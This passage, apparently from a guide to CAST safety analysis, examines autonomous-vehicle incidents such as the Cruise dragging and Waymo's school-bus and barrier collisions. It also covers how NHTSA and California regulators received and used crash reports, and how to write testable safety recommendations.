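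The same argument came up again after the 2023 recall. Tesla had released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. Both were related to what NHTSA had investigated, but Tesla left them out of the recall. NHTSA asked why, and requested the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update. Carmakers must report the defect and the remedy in a recall without being asked, but NHTSA had to notice these updates before it could ask about them.

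Some corrective updates don't need a recall. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone, after reports of about 100 crashes, none with injuries. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) reports that Tesla sent out six updates. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case in April 2026 because the crashes were mostly at low speed and caused only minor damage. It seems sensible to base the need for a recall on how severe the likely harm is, although the maker has to judge that first and has a reason to judge it low.

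Many other countries involve the authorities before makers release an update. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union and Japan among other places, requires makers to have an approved system for managing updates. They must record software versions, tell users about each update, and check beforehand whether it affects anything the authorities approved before the model went on sale. If it does, the maker needs a new or extended approval. China has gone further, requiring makers since February 2025 to file updates with the industry ministry before release and to get approval for some changes to safety and automated driving. Makers there may not use an update to conceal a defect. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually learns of a bad update from problems on the road.

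Prior approval gives the regulator a more current process model, but an approval office would not necessarily have caught the school-bus fault. Waymo's August release changed a prediction method, which became dangerous only when it interacted with an older rule beside a stopped bus. Approval can also delay repairs. Waymo started sending its school-bus fix six days after deciding on it, and an extra month of review would have left children exposed to the old version for longer. A workable compromise might let makers send urgent repairs and restrictions immediately but require advance notice of changes that expand what the car does.

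### Questions to ask of any update

An analyst should first find out who knew about the change. Release notes cover only what owners were told. Waymo owns every car it recalled, so it had no outside owners to notify, but bus drivers, police officers and its own remote assistants all expected the cars to behave in certain ways. The analyst should find out what each group was told, when, and whether it covered the situation in which they had to act. A note such as "Improved behaviour around school buses" would not help a remote assistant decide how to answer a yes-or-no question about a bus's lights.

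The next step is to establish what anyone measured after the release, and whether they chose the measure beforehand. A useful measure counts the hazard whatever its cause, expresses it as a rate per mile or per encounter, and separates old software versions from new ones. If possible, the data should also come from outside the company. Austin's bus cameras provided such data, and without them people outside Waymo might never have learned of the violation on 1 December.

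Finally, the analyst should look for the earlier assumption that the update made false. One way is to mark the changed component on the control structure and follow every arrow that leaves it. Each controller that uses the component's output was designed around the old behaviour, so the analyst should review every related STPA scenario, including those that engineers had closed as solved. For Waymo's August release, an arrow would have led from the new predictions to the rule about obstructing buses, and the analyst would then have had to ask what that rule does when the bus is stopped and the prediction is wrong.

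## Analysing the regulators and the information that reaches them

By the time Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that it had fixed its school-bus fault, a bus camera in Austin had already recorded another violation. NHTSA had no cameras of its own there, so it relied on other people's accounts to judge whether the fix had worked.

In STAMP, a regulator is a controller with its own process model, and it builds much of that model from what companies report. A CAST analyst therefore asks what each agency could do, what it knew, who told it and how late the information arrived.

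| Agency | Powers | Main sources of information | Delay in a known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Writes vehicle standards, demands records, investigates defects, can order recalls and impose fines | Companies' crash reports, complaints, news, its own tests | Had the video of the Cruise dragging the next day and opened an investigation after 14 days |
| NTSB | Investigates crashes it selects, can demand evidence, recommends changes | Its own inspections and interviews, data from the companies involved | Published its Williston report after 16 months |
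| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Grants, restricts and suspends permits to test or operate automated vehicles | Companies' briefings and reports, police | Had the full Cruise video after 11 days and suspended the permits after 22 |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Grants permits to carry passengers in those vehicles, fines companies | Companies' filings and answers to questions | Had the full Cruise video after 17 days |

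The NTSB usually lets the manufacturer take part in an investigation and supply data, on condition that the manufacturer does not publish findings early. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation for breaking this condition. In California, the DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the CPUC decides whether the company may carry passengers in it.

### Why NHTSA usually acts after harm

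US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they can begin selling them without NHTSA's approval. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. No federal standard requires driving software to recognise a stopped school bus or a person under the car, so companies don't have to certify how well their software drives. To intervene, NHTSA has to show that the vehicle has a defect posing an unreasonable risk, and the evidence is usually a series of crashes.

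Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how early NHTSA can act. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit covers how Tesla certified the car, including which standards Tesla decided did not apply. NHTSA could hardly have acted sooner under this system, but the cars were already on the road, and the audit covers their equipment rather than their driving.

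Until 2021, NHTSA also had few ways to notice patterns in crashes of automated cars. Its older early-warning reports came quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automated driving or driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, even a fatal crash went unreported unless somebody had already alleged a defect. NHTSA issued the Standing General Order to fill that gap.

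### A control structure for a whole road system

*Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (*Ergonomics*, 2023) used STAMP to look for gaps of this kind across the whole of Australia. The researchers drafted a control structure in three two-hour workshops, starting from an earlier model of dangerous driving in one Australian state. Ten specialists from government, industry and universities then checked the draft in a two-hour online session. As concrete examples, they considered Level 4 vehicles and cameras that detect drivers using phones.

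The finished diagram has 13 international bodies at the top, such as standards organisations and foreign carmakers. Below them are two hierarchies of five levels, one for designing and building technology and one for operating it. The largest level, which contains government agencies, industry associations, courts and universities, has 28 actors on the design side and 33 on the operations side. The researchers suggest that so many bodies will find it hard to coordinate and share information.

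They looked for gaps by reviewing the specialists' comments, comparing the diagram with published control structures for aviation, rail, construction and military missile simulation, and discussing what else was missing. The first column below lists some of the gaps they found. The second column compares those gaps with the American cases and is not part of the study.

| Gap in Australia | In the United States |
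|---|---|
| No road-safety regulator independent of government | NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation, so the gap is similar |
| No independent investigator of road crashes | The NTSB does this work, but only for a few crashes |
| No process for passing on risks that designers could not remove | Tesla knew that its software was not designed for crossing traffic, but no known channel carried this to Florida's road authority |
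| No regular monitoring of how people adapt to new technology | Drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study looked away more after a few weeks, and NHTSA receives no routine data on this |
| No monitoring of modifications and workarounds | Owners could buy weights that imitate a hand on the steering wheel, until NHTSA told one seller to stop in 2018 |

Comparing road transport with other industries is a practical way to find gaps, because an analyst looking only at roads can easily overlook a missing safeguard. The comparison also assumes that what works for a few hundred airlines would work for millions of drivers. The researchers did not test whether any of the gaps had contributed to a crash, and even a complete diagram would not show this. The United States has an independent investigator, which Australia lacks, but Tesla and NHTSA could both decline to follow its recommendations on where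 Autopilot can operate.

A feedback line on a diagram doesn't show the quality of the information it carries. NHTSA and the two California agencies received feedback from Tesla and Cruise, but their understanding was still wrong or incomplete.

### The 40% that came from missing miles

When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the cars received Autosteer. It had compared the number of airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven before and after installation. Tesla quoted the figure for about a year and a half, often after another of its cars had crashed.

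Randy Whitfield, a statistician at Quality Control Systems, obtained the data and repeated the calculation. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, from Safety Research & Strategies, describes what he found. Safety Research & Strategies campaigns for stricter vehicle regulation and often works with Whitfield, so its commentary is partisan, but the problem he identified is a matter of arithmetic.

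To divide each car's mileage into the periods before and after Autosteer was installed, NHTSA needed the odometer reading at installation. Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars (13%) had complete mileage data and had been driven in both periods. NHTSA counted miles it could not assign to either period as zero. Most of these miles were driven before installation, so the calculated crash rate for that period was too high.

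An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a fleet has 10 airbag crashes in 10 million miles before an update and 10 in 10 million miles after it, so nothing has changed. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing, the calculation becomes:

Before: 10 / 6 = 1.67 crashes per million miles

After: 10 / 10 = 1.00 crash per million miles

The rate seems to have fallen by 40%.

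In the 5,714 cars with complete data, Whitfield found that the crash rate had risen by 59%. This is good evidence against NHTSA's figure, but it does little to show that Autosteer caused crashes, because the subset is small and may differ from the rest of the fleet. Both calculations also compare cars before and after Autosteer was installed, without showing whether it was on when they crashed. The safest conclusion is that the data could not show whether Autosteer raised or lowered the crash rate.

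Whitfield needed 641 days and a lawsuit to get the data. NHTSA refused his request in July 2017, saying that disclosure would harm Tesla competitively and reveal the agency's internal deliberations. Judge Dabney Friedrich found neither argument convincing and wrote that NHTSA appeared to have done "a straightforward mathematical calculation". After her ruling in September 2018, NHTSA withdrew its promise to Tesla of confidentiality and released the data.

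An analyst would also ask why NHTSA made the calculation. According to Safety Research & Strategies, the agency had not asked Tesla for airbag figures in its formal request for information. The investigation was largely about why the emergency braking had not prevented the Williston crash. A favourable number from the manufacturer fitted the conclusion that the system had no defect, and outsiders could not check it while the data were secret.

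### What Cruise told each agency

By the morning after the dragging, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Some of them briefed officials that day. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed with the CPUC, they planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event, let it "speak for itself", and answer if officials asked about the second movement.

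| Agency | Briefing on 3 October 2023 | Full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | In an online meeting that morning, the video stopped at the moment of impact and nobody restarted it. Cruise did not mention the drag. | Sent at 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV | At 11:30 a.m., Cruise played a video that froze or went blank at times. It did not mention the drag. | Uploaded on 13 October |
| CPUC | In a phone call at about 12:30 p.m., Cruise did not mention the drag. The two sides disagree about whether it offered to show the video. | Sent on 19 October |
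| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | At 3:30 p.m., the video played properly, as many as six times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. | Shown that day |

The meeting with the city departments comes closest to a controlled comparison. The presenter and the recording were the same as in the NHTSA meeting, and officials noticed the drag once they could see it. Two Cruise employees who had not watched the video before also noticed the movement at once. The video could therefore have informed the other agencies if it had played properly, but Cruise could also have told them about the drag in one sentence, without relying on an internet connection.

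At the NHTSA meeting, during a discussion of how firefighters had wanted the car kept still, someone said that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible response. No one from Cruise added that the car had done this. Accounts differ on whether Cruise's Matthew Wood or a regulator made the remark first.

Cruise did not correct the omission in its written reports either. NHTSA's order required a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the drag drafted the first report, and two lawyers and a communications director had the chance to review it. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It mentioned the drag only in the third, on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it.

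Cruise did not send the DMV a formal report describing the crash. At the time, California had a crash form with a section for describing what happened, but Cruise concluded that it applied only to vehicles running on a testing permit. The car that dragged the woman was running on a deployment permit, the next stage up, which allowed the company to do more but, by Cruise's interpretation, required less reporting.

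Cruise and the DMV still disagree about which video the officials saw on 3 October. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise staff who attended say Wood played the full version, and a search of his computer could not settle whether he did. On 13 October, when Cruise showed different footage, a DMV official reportedly asked where the nine-camera view was. This suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full version, though not necessarily the end. Quinn Emanuel reasonably calls the dispute irrelevant, because Cruise never told the DMV in words about the drag.

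The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the cars might not respond safely after an incident involving a pedestrian, and because Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. Cruise offered to pay the CPUC a $75,000 penalty in January 2024 and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. Two months later, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine.

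That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm had not interviewed any regulators, and some of its own evidence suggested such an intention. Two employees had heard that a colleague came out of the DMV meeting relieved that officials had not noticed the drag. A CAST analyst does not have to decide whether anyone at Cruise meant to deceive the regulators, because showing the video without explaining it would have left the agencies badly informed even if everyone at Cruise had acted in good faith.

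The penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that General Motors was funding heavily. The suspension had a far greater effect because it stopped the service immediately.

### What companies must report

Cruise had to file its three reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The order requires a company to report certain crashes if its driver assistance or automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes count and how quickly companies must report them.

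| Crash | Deadline before 16 June 2025 | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital for treatment, or is hit while walking or cycling, for example | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, automated driving | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, Level 2 | 5 days | No report needed for this reason alone |
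| Other property damage, automated driving | The following month | The following month, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |

Companies that learn something new about a crash must now correct their earlier five-day report by the 15th of the following month. Under this rule, if Cruise had unknowingly left the dragging out of an October report and learned of it later that month, it could have waited until 15 November to correct the report.

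In early 2025 there was speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Instead, NHTSA kept it in lighter form. The agency invited comments in March 2026 and received 14, most of which favoured continuing the order. For instance, AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* supported an extension. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, kept the requirements unchanged and announced plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The present version runs until April 2028.

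The reporting deadline starts when the company learns of a crash, so it ensures timely reports only if the company learns of crashes promptly. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports described crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If that is right, the feedback channel had failed inside Tesla, and NHTSA could not have known whether few reports in a month meant few crashes.

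The order also leaves out dangerous driving that does not end in a crash. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition from September 2026 about Tesla Robotaxis, supported by three links to videos. Companies do not have to report such driving, so NHTSA depended on a member of the public with a camera. NHTSA had considered requiring companies to report near misses but decided that the burden on them would be too great.

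### Why the reports do not give crash rates

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) calculates that Tesla files roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports. Neither number shows that a Tesla is more likely to crash than another car. Lambert thinks Tesla's systems probably cover more miles than anyone else's.

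Companies do not have to report how many miles their systems drive, and they differ in how many crashes they learn about. A company whose cars upload data after an impact can learn of a crash within minutes, while one whose cars lack that ability may hear of it only if the owner complains or sues. The invented figures below show what happens when regulators know neither the mileage nor the share of crashes each company learns about.

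| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the reporting rules | 100 | 40 |
| Share the maker learns about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 8 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 200 million | 20 million |
| Reports per million miles | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 2.00 |

B's system crashes four times as often per mile as A's, but A has about 12 times as many reported crashes. Even after dividing by mileage, A's reported rate is slightly higher than B's. Publishing mileage would therefore help but would not be enough, and even a correct crash rate would need adjusting for the roads where people use each system.

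NHTSA warns that the totals in some charts of the data exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies may have reported the same one. The 2025 changes also make it risky to compare years, since a fall in reported minor robotaxi crashes after June 2025 could simply reflect the new damage threshold. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and uses it to pick out crashes to examine more closely, and a good description of one crash can help more with this than an accurate total.

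### Descriptions that the public cannot read

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla withholds all three on virtually all its driver-assistance reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

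NHTSA still receives the full text, but the redactions keep the information from researchers, road authorities, other carmakers and others who might notice what the regulator has missed. For example, Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, which an analyst would want to know first.

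Lambert has tried to rebuild part of this feedback by matching the public fields, such as city, month, speed and time, to fatal crashes in the local news. This method can identify a crash that nobody had connected with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, although it cannot show what the software did.

Tesla long withheld the narratives of its Robotaxi crashes too, but some can now be read. One from Dallas in September 2026 appears in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. The standard fields record a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation. In the narrative, which makes the crash look less serious, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a work zone, and one of its two passengers later claimed to have sought medical care.

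Narratives can also show which controller to examine. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a Tesla filing from that summer classed one crash as a remote-operator collision. The analyst of such a crash has to examine what the operator could see and do, as well as the driving software. If the public record showed only that an automated Model Y had hit something, most readers would blame the software.

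Companies have some good reasons for keeping details private and reporting less. A narrative may reveal how a system works or what a company is about to change. Raw counts can lead to unfair headlines, especially about a maker whose cars report their own crashes. Companies also told NHTSA that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends and made early reports less accurate. NHTSA accepted much of this, noting that its own follow-up often took several days and that companies usually telephoned about serious crashes anyway.

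The argument about deadlines is fairly convincing. Cruise's first report was on time but left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and four more days might have given a supervisor time to notice the omission. The cost of reporting is a weaker objection. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year at about two hours each, and estimates annual labour costs of $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report.

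The case for hiding whole narratives is weaker still. The order requires companies to tailor their claims narrowly, and the form requires them to bracket the specific words they want to protect. Tesla could conceal a sensor setting and still publish that the car had stopped in a traffic lane. Four large competitors publish their accounts without any obvious damage, and Tesla did not persuade the judge in Whitfield's lawsuit with its arguments about competitive harm. NHTSA can reject a claim, but as long as it doesn't, withholding everything is the easiest choice for the company.

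Unfair headlines are a real problem, but secrecy makes them more likely. Without mileage or narratives, journalists have little to report except the count.

### Why each agency's conduct made sense

An analyst using CAST asks why the regulators' conduct seemed reasonable to them, rather than concluding that they were careless or too close to the companies. The Cruise record contains unusually good evidence on this question.

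The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss expanding the company's fleet. Before he arrived, a senior Cruise executive sent him a summary of the crash that did not mention that the car had dragged the victim. The officials then watched video of a human driver hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise staff recalled that some officials were so shocked they looked away. The crash would have seemed to them to be the other driver's fault, and they had no reason to ask whether the Cruise car had moved again after stopping. A Cruise executive later wrote of such agencies that "they rely on us a lot more than we anticipate".

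The CPUC's analyst mainly asked whether anyone had been riding in the car, a natural question for an agency that licenses passenger services. The answer was no. Two days later, the commission sent Cruise written questions. It had heard nothing to suggest that the matter was urgent, so it gave Cruise 14 days to reply, and Cruise used all of them.

**NHTSA** had the full video on the first afternoon. It looks for defects across a whole fleet, so it grouped the dragging with three other incidents involving pedestrians and opened an investigation two weeks after the crash, which was quick by its standards. But NHTSA had no power to suspend the company's permit. The DMV did, but it received the video ten days after NHTSA. The DMV says it first learned of the drag from another government agency. An analyst should ask which agency, when, and whether anybody was responsible for passing on such news.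 The DMV has since gained another source of information. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must forward it to the department.

The NTSB is constrained differently because it cannot compel changes. Its influence depends on findings that are hard for companies and regulators to dispute, so it makes sense for the agency to spend more than a year on a report, although a carmaker may have replaced the software several times by then.

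NHTSA's decision to lighten reporting also looks reasonable from the agency's position. It expects about 38 reports per working day, and it found that reports of minor collisions rarely led to further action. An analyst with access to NHTSA would ask how many people read the reports, how they choose which to pursue, and whether anyone returns to the ones they set aside. Before a robotaxi pulled over with a person underneath it, a single report of one pulling over after a light collision would probably have looked minor too.

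## Writing recommendations and checking the analysis

A finding explains part of a crash but doesn't specify what anyone should do. For example, one finding from the Cruise dragging incident is that the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping because its software had misclassified the impact. To turn that into a recommendation, an analyst has to name the safety constraint that must hold in future, the controller who must act, the feedback that will show whether the action worked, and a date.

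The constraint should describe what the car does, not how its software works. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) instead placed the defect in one subsystem, the collision detector, and described the risky case as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was a new version of the detector. Even with that update, a car could drive off with a cyclist underneath if another part of the software gave the command.

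Aviation has a better model for correcting unsafe conditions. According to Bauranov, in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, the US Federal Aviation Administration defines the unsafe condition, lets each airline choose a fix, and requires proof that the condition is gone from the airline's fleet. Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, wants NHTSA to issue similar directives for driverless cars. Each would describe the unsafe behaviour, set a deadline and apply to every operator, not only the one that crashed first.

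A recommendation should assign action to the controller with the power to enforce the constraint, which is often not the one closest to the crash. The feedback should measure how often the hazard occurs. Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones in summer 2026 had an owner and a completion date, but only a count of later incursions showed that the hazard remained.

### A weak recommendation and a strong one

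"Remind drivers to pay attention" has none of the four parts. It gives the job to the people whose lapses it is meant to prevent, and nobody can tell whether it has worked. A carmaker could comply by adding a seventeenth warning to the manual that Joshua Brown already had. A stronger version might read:

> By 30 June 2027, Tesla will ensure that any driver who looks away from the road for five seconds with driver assistance on is warned until they look back. Every quarter, Tesla will report to NHTSA the share of driving time that drivers spend looking away, separately for each software version.

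The five-second limit matches Ford's system, though a different limit may turn out to be better. The feedback measures where drivers look because the drivers in Mueller and colleagues' study learned to answer warnings faster while watching the road less. This version of the recommendation is specific enough to debate, and it has drawbacks that the reminder doesn't. It would annoy some attentive drivers, require a camera that watches people in their own cars, and leave Tesla to decide what to do about older cars without one.

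### Four recommendations from the Cruise crash

Suppose an analyst wrote the recommendations below on 1 February 2024, just after Cruise filed the two outside reports on the crash. The first three build on Koopman's proposals and the last on Bauranov's, but neither wrote them in this form.

| Who must act | Constraint | Feedback | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car:** the driving software, which Cruise's engineers must change | After any contact that the software did not plan, the car must stay still until someone has checked around and under it | Number of times a car moves after contact without a recorded check, and minutes of blocked lane per contact | Before driverless service resumes |
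| **Company:** Cruise's chief executive | After a severe injury, cars with the same software must not run without a driver until engineers can explain what the car did | Hours from injury to pause, in real cases and in drills that an outsider times | 1 March 2024 |
| **Remote staff:** the first person to connect to the car | News of a possible injury must reach the emergency services and the incident leader within two minutes | Call logs compared with the times on the car's video, for every collision and for unannounced drills | 1 April 2024 |
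| **Regulator:** NHTSA | When one company's driverless cars behave dangerously, every company running such cars must test its own for the same behaviour | Each company's test results, then later reports of cars that moved on after contact | Letters by 1 March 2024, answers by 1 May |

The car's feedback includes blocked lanes because the fix could cause cars to block lanes again, which pulling over was probably meant to prevent. The remote staff's duty to call applies to contractors as well as employees, and the company must give them the phone numbers and authority they need to do it.

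Bauranov argues that Congress would have to give NHTSA the power to issue orders across companies before it could follow the regulator's recommendation, because it can compel recalls only for defects in vehicles of the same design. But NHTSA can already require companies to answer questions. Its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter to Waymo, contains 11 sets of questions, and Waymo could be fined up to $27,168 per violation per day for failing to answer. NHTSA could probably have sent a similar letter to every operator after the Cruise crash without a new law.

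### A checklist for someone else's analysis

Five questions expose most of the weaknesses in a published analysis, whether or not its author used CAST.

1. **Does it stop at the driver?** Find the last "because" in the argument and see whom it describes. Ergin's five whys ended with what drivers know about automation. A company report can stop in the same way at a higher level. Koopman quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation of Cruise's conduct, which includes "poor leadership" and "mistakes in judgment". Those phrases do for managers what "driver error" does for drivers.
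2. **Does every controller have a process model and a reason?** Choose the controller who comes out worst and look for an account of what that person believed at the time. An honest blank is acceptable. Cruise redacted its engineers' reasons for the pull-over rule, so an analyst can only record the question.
3. **Is inference marked as inference?** Each statement about what someone thought should rest on an interview, a document or a log, or else carry a word such as "probably". This matters most when the driver has died.
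4. **Are regulators inside the boundary?** It isn't enough to mention them as the people a company misled. They need their own powers, information and reasons, and usually at least one recommendation.
5. **Does it explain any event outside its own case?** An explanation that fits one crash perfectly may be little more than a retelling of it. If it has found a real weakness in control, it should also fit other events that the analyst did not use to build it.

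### Testing the Cruise analysis on a Waymo collision

Bauranov describes a crash to which the last question might apply. Eight months after the Cruise dragging, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. By Bauranov's account, the barrier hooked onto the car, which kept pushing it and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping.

Waymo's description, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8152* (2024), confirms most of this. The collision happened in San Francisco in June 2024, at 8:15 p.m. The car had no driver and was travelling at 3 mph, and nobody was injured. But Waymo's description puts the events in a slightly different order. The front of the car touched the portable barrier before the right turn and pushed it round the corner, where the barrier's edge struck a parked postal van. The car began to pull over only after that, and the barrier struck two more postal vans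 and two cars. Waymo wrote that the car "pushed" the barrier and did not mention any hooking.

The recommendations depend on the order of events. In Bauranov's version, the attempt to pull over seems to cause all the damage, so a better rule for pulling over might have prevented it. According to Waymo's report, the car was already pushing the barrier during ordinary driving, so a rule only for pulling over would have applied too late to protect the first van. The report also doesn't explain why the car pulled over. The car may have been responding to the collision or stopping for an unrelated reason.

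Cruise's recall would not have helped, because it covered only Cruise's cars and described a pedestrian on the ground. The recommendations for the company and the remote staff would not have applied either, because nobody was hurt. The recommendation for the car does cover hitting the barrier, because it applies to any unplanned contact. A version limited to contact with a possible person might not have covered it if Waymo's software had correctly identified the barrier.

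Even the broader wording works only if the car detects the contact, and a push at 3 mph may produce accelerometer readings much like those with no contact. In a letter dated 11 June 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo for a record of whether the car had detected each of several other collisions. An analyst working from the Cruise crash could easily overlook this problem, because Cruise's software did detect that the car had hit something. The barrier collision therefore supports the constraint and adds the requirement that the car be able to detect when it is pushing or dragging an object.

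A letter to every operator, with answers due by May 2024, would have reached Waymo in time, but whether it would have prevented the collision depends on what NHTSA asked. Asking only whether cars move after hitting a pedestrian would not have covered the barrier. Asking what they do after any contact might have led Waymo's engineers to test something like it.

NHTSA's investigation of Waymo began in May 2024 with 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency closed it after 14 months, citing two recalls. One followed a collision with a utility pole. The other, which NHTSA (2025) described as covering 1,212 driving systems, concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Both recalls dealt with collisions themselves, whereas the lesson from Cruise was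 about what a car does after a collision.

Waymo's cars have also continued to hit barriers since the November 2024 software update that addressed collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11467* (2025) describes a car in Los Angeles that stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it at 2 mph. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-12046* (2025), a car hit a movable barrier in a car park at 5 mph. These incidents show that engineers can't rely on avoiding every contact and still need a rule for what happens after one, though two minor contacts in a growing fleet don't show that the update failed.

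The barrier collision is a fairly weak test of the Cruise analysis, because Bauranov chose it for its resemblance to the dragging. A stronger test would take every reported contact in, say, a year and count how often the car moved afterward, how often it had detected the contact, and how often moving made the harm worse. Bauranov writes that robotaxis keep moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, but gives no counts.

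### Objections to the method

Anyone who knows how a crash ended can write a rule that would have prevented it, so Cruise's staff had a point when they objected to questions about predicting that a pedestrian would fly from one car into the path of another. The strength of the objection depends on how the constraint is worded. "Predict where a struck pedestrian will land" relies on hindsight, but an engineer could have written and defended "Stay still after an unexplained contact" before any robotaxi had hit anybody.

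In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend using hindsight early through a premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. They also argue that people often knew of the hazards behind famous disasters, such as Chernobyl and the space shuttle Challenger, and didn't act. But a list of disasters can't show how many equally well-known hazards never led to one, so some of the hindsight objection still holds. Cruise needed about three weeks of data searches and simulation to work out how likely a repeat was, even though it knew by then what to look for.

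Critics also object that the analyst chooses the boundary, which limits the possible conclusions. The barrier collision is useful evidence if the boundary includes robotaxi companies and their regulator, but irrelevant if it includes only Cruise. A good check is to redraw the boundary once wider and once narrower and see which recommendations change. The recommendation that the vehicle stay still after contact appears in both versions, while a recommendation to NHTSA appears only in the wider one.

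Critics can also fairly say that Leveson's general claim about inadequate control is hard to refute, but CAST findings about a particular car can be tested. Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, and engineers can check this by replaying the recorded data. Claims about organisations are harder to test because nobody can rerun the night of the crash with a better-organised crisis team, but timed drills can show whether a new procedure relays news faster. If the analyst sets the measure and the date in advance, others can see whether a recommendation has failed.

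The complaint about accountability is the most serious in practice. If the driver, the engineers, the managers and the regulator all contributed, each can blame the others. But courts have to apportion fault. The Key Largo jury, for instance, had to decide what percentage was Tesla's.

Kroll and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility the "problem of many hands". They also describe the opposite danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. Their example is the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. They prefer to spread safety duties widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. A CAST analyst can do the same by identifying the many causes of a crash and giving each recommendation one named owner. A court may use the analyst's explanation as evidence, but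 it decides liability under separate rules.

A detailed model can also create false confidence. A control structure with 60 boxes looks thorough, and a company might present it as evidence that its cars are safe. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation is necessary but is not "a talisman", and that safety practices become hazards themselves if people believe they have "solved" safety. They are writing about AI organisations in general, not about CAST, but a control diagram could have the same effect. Publishing the unanswered questions with the diagram, and continuing to collect feedback after the recommendations are complete, guards against this.

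### How often crashes happen

CAST explains how control failed in one case, so it cannot give a crash rate. The explanation would be equally correct if the failure happened once in a million miles or once in a billion. To judge frequency, researchers compare a whole fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers.

The most informative recent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies have had to report scrapes to NHTSA that most drivers would never mention to the police, so a simple count would make driverless cars look bad. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. To be cautious, they counted doubtful cases as reportable. That left 159 crashes, 64 of which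 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeway driving.

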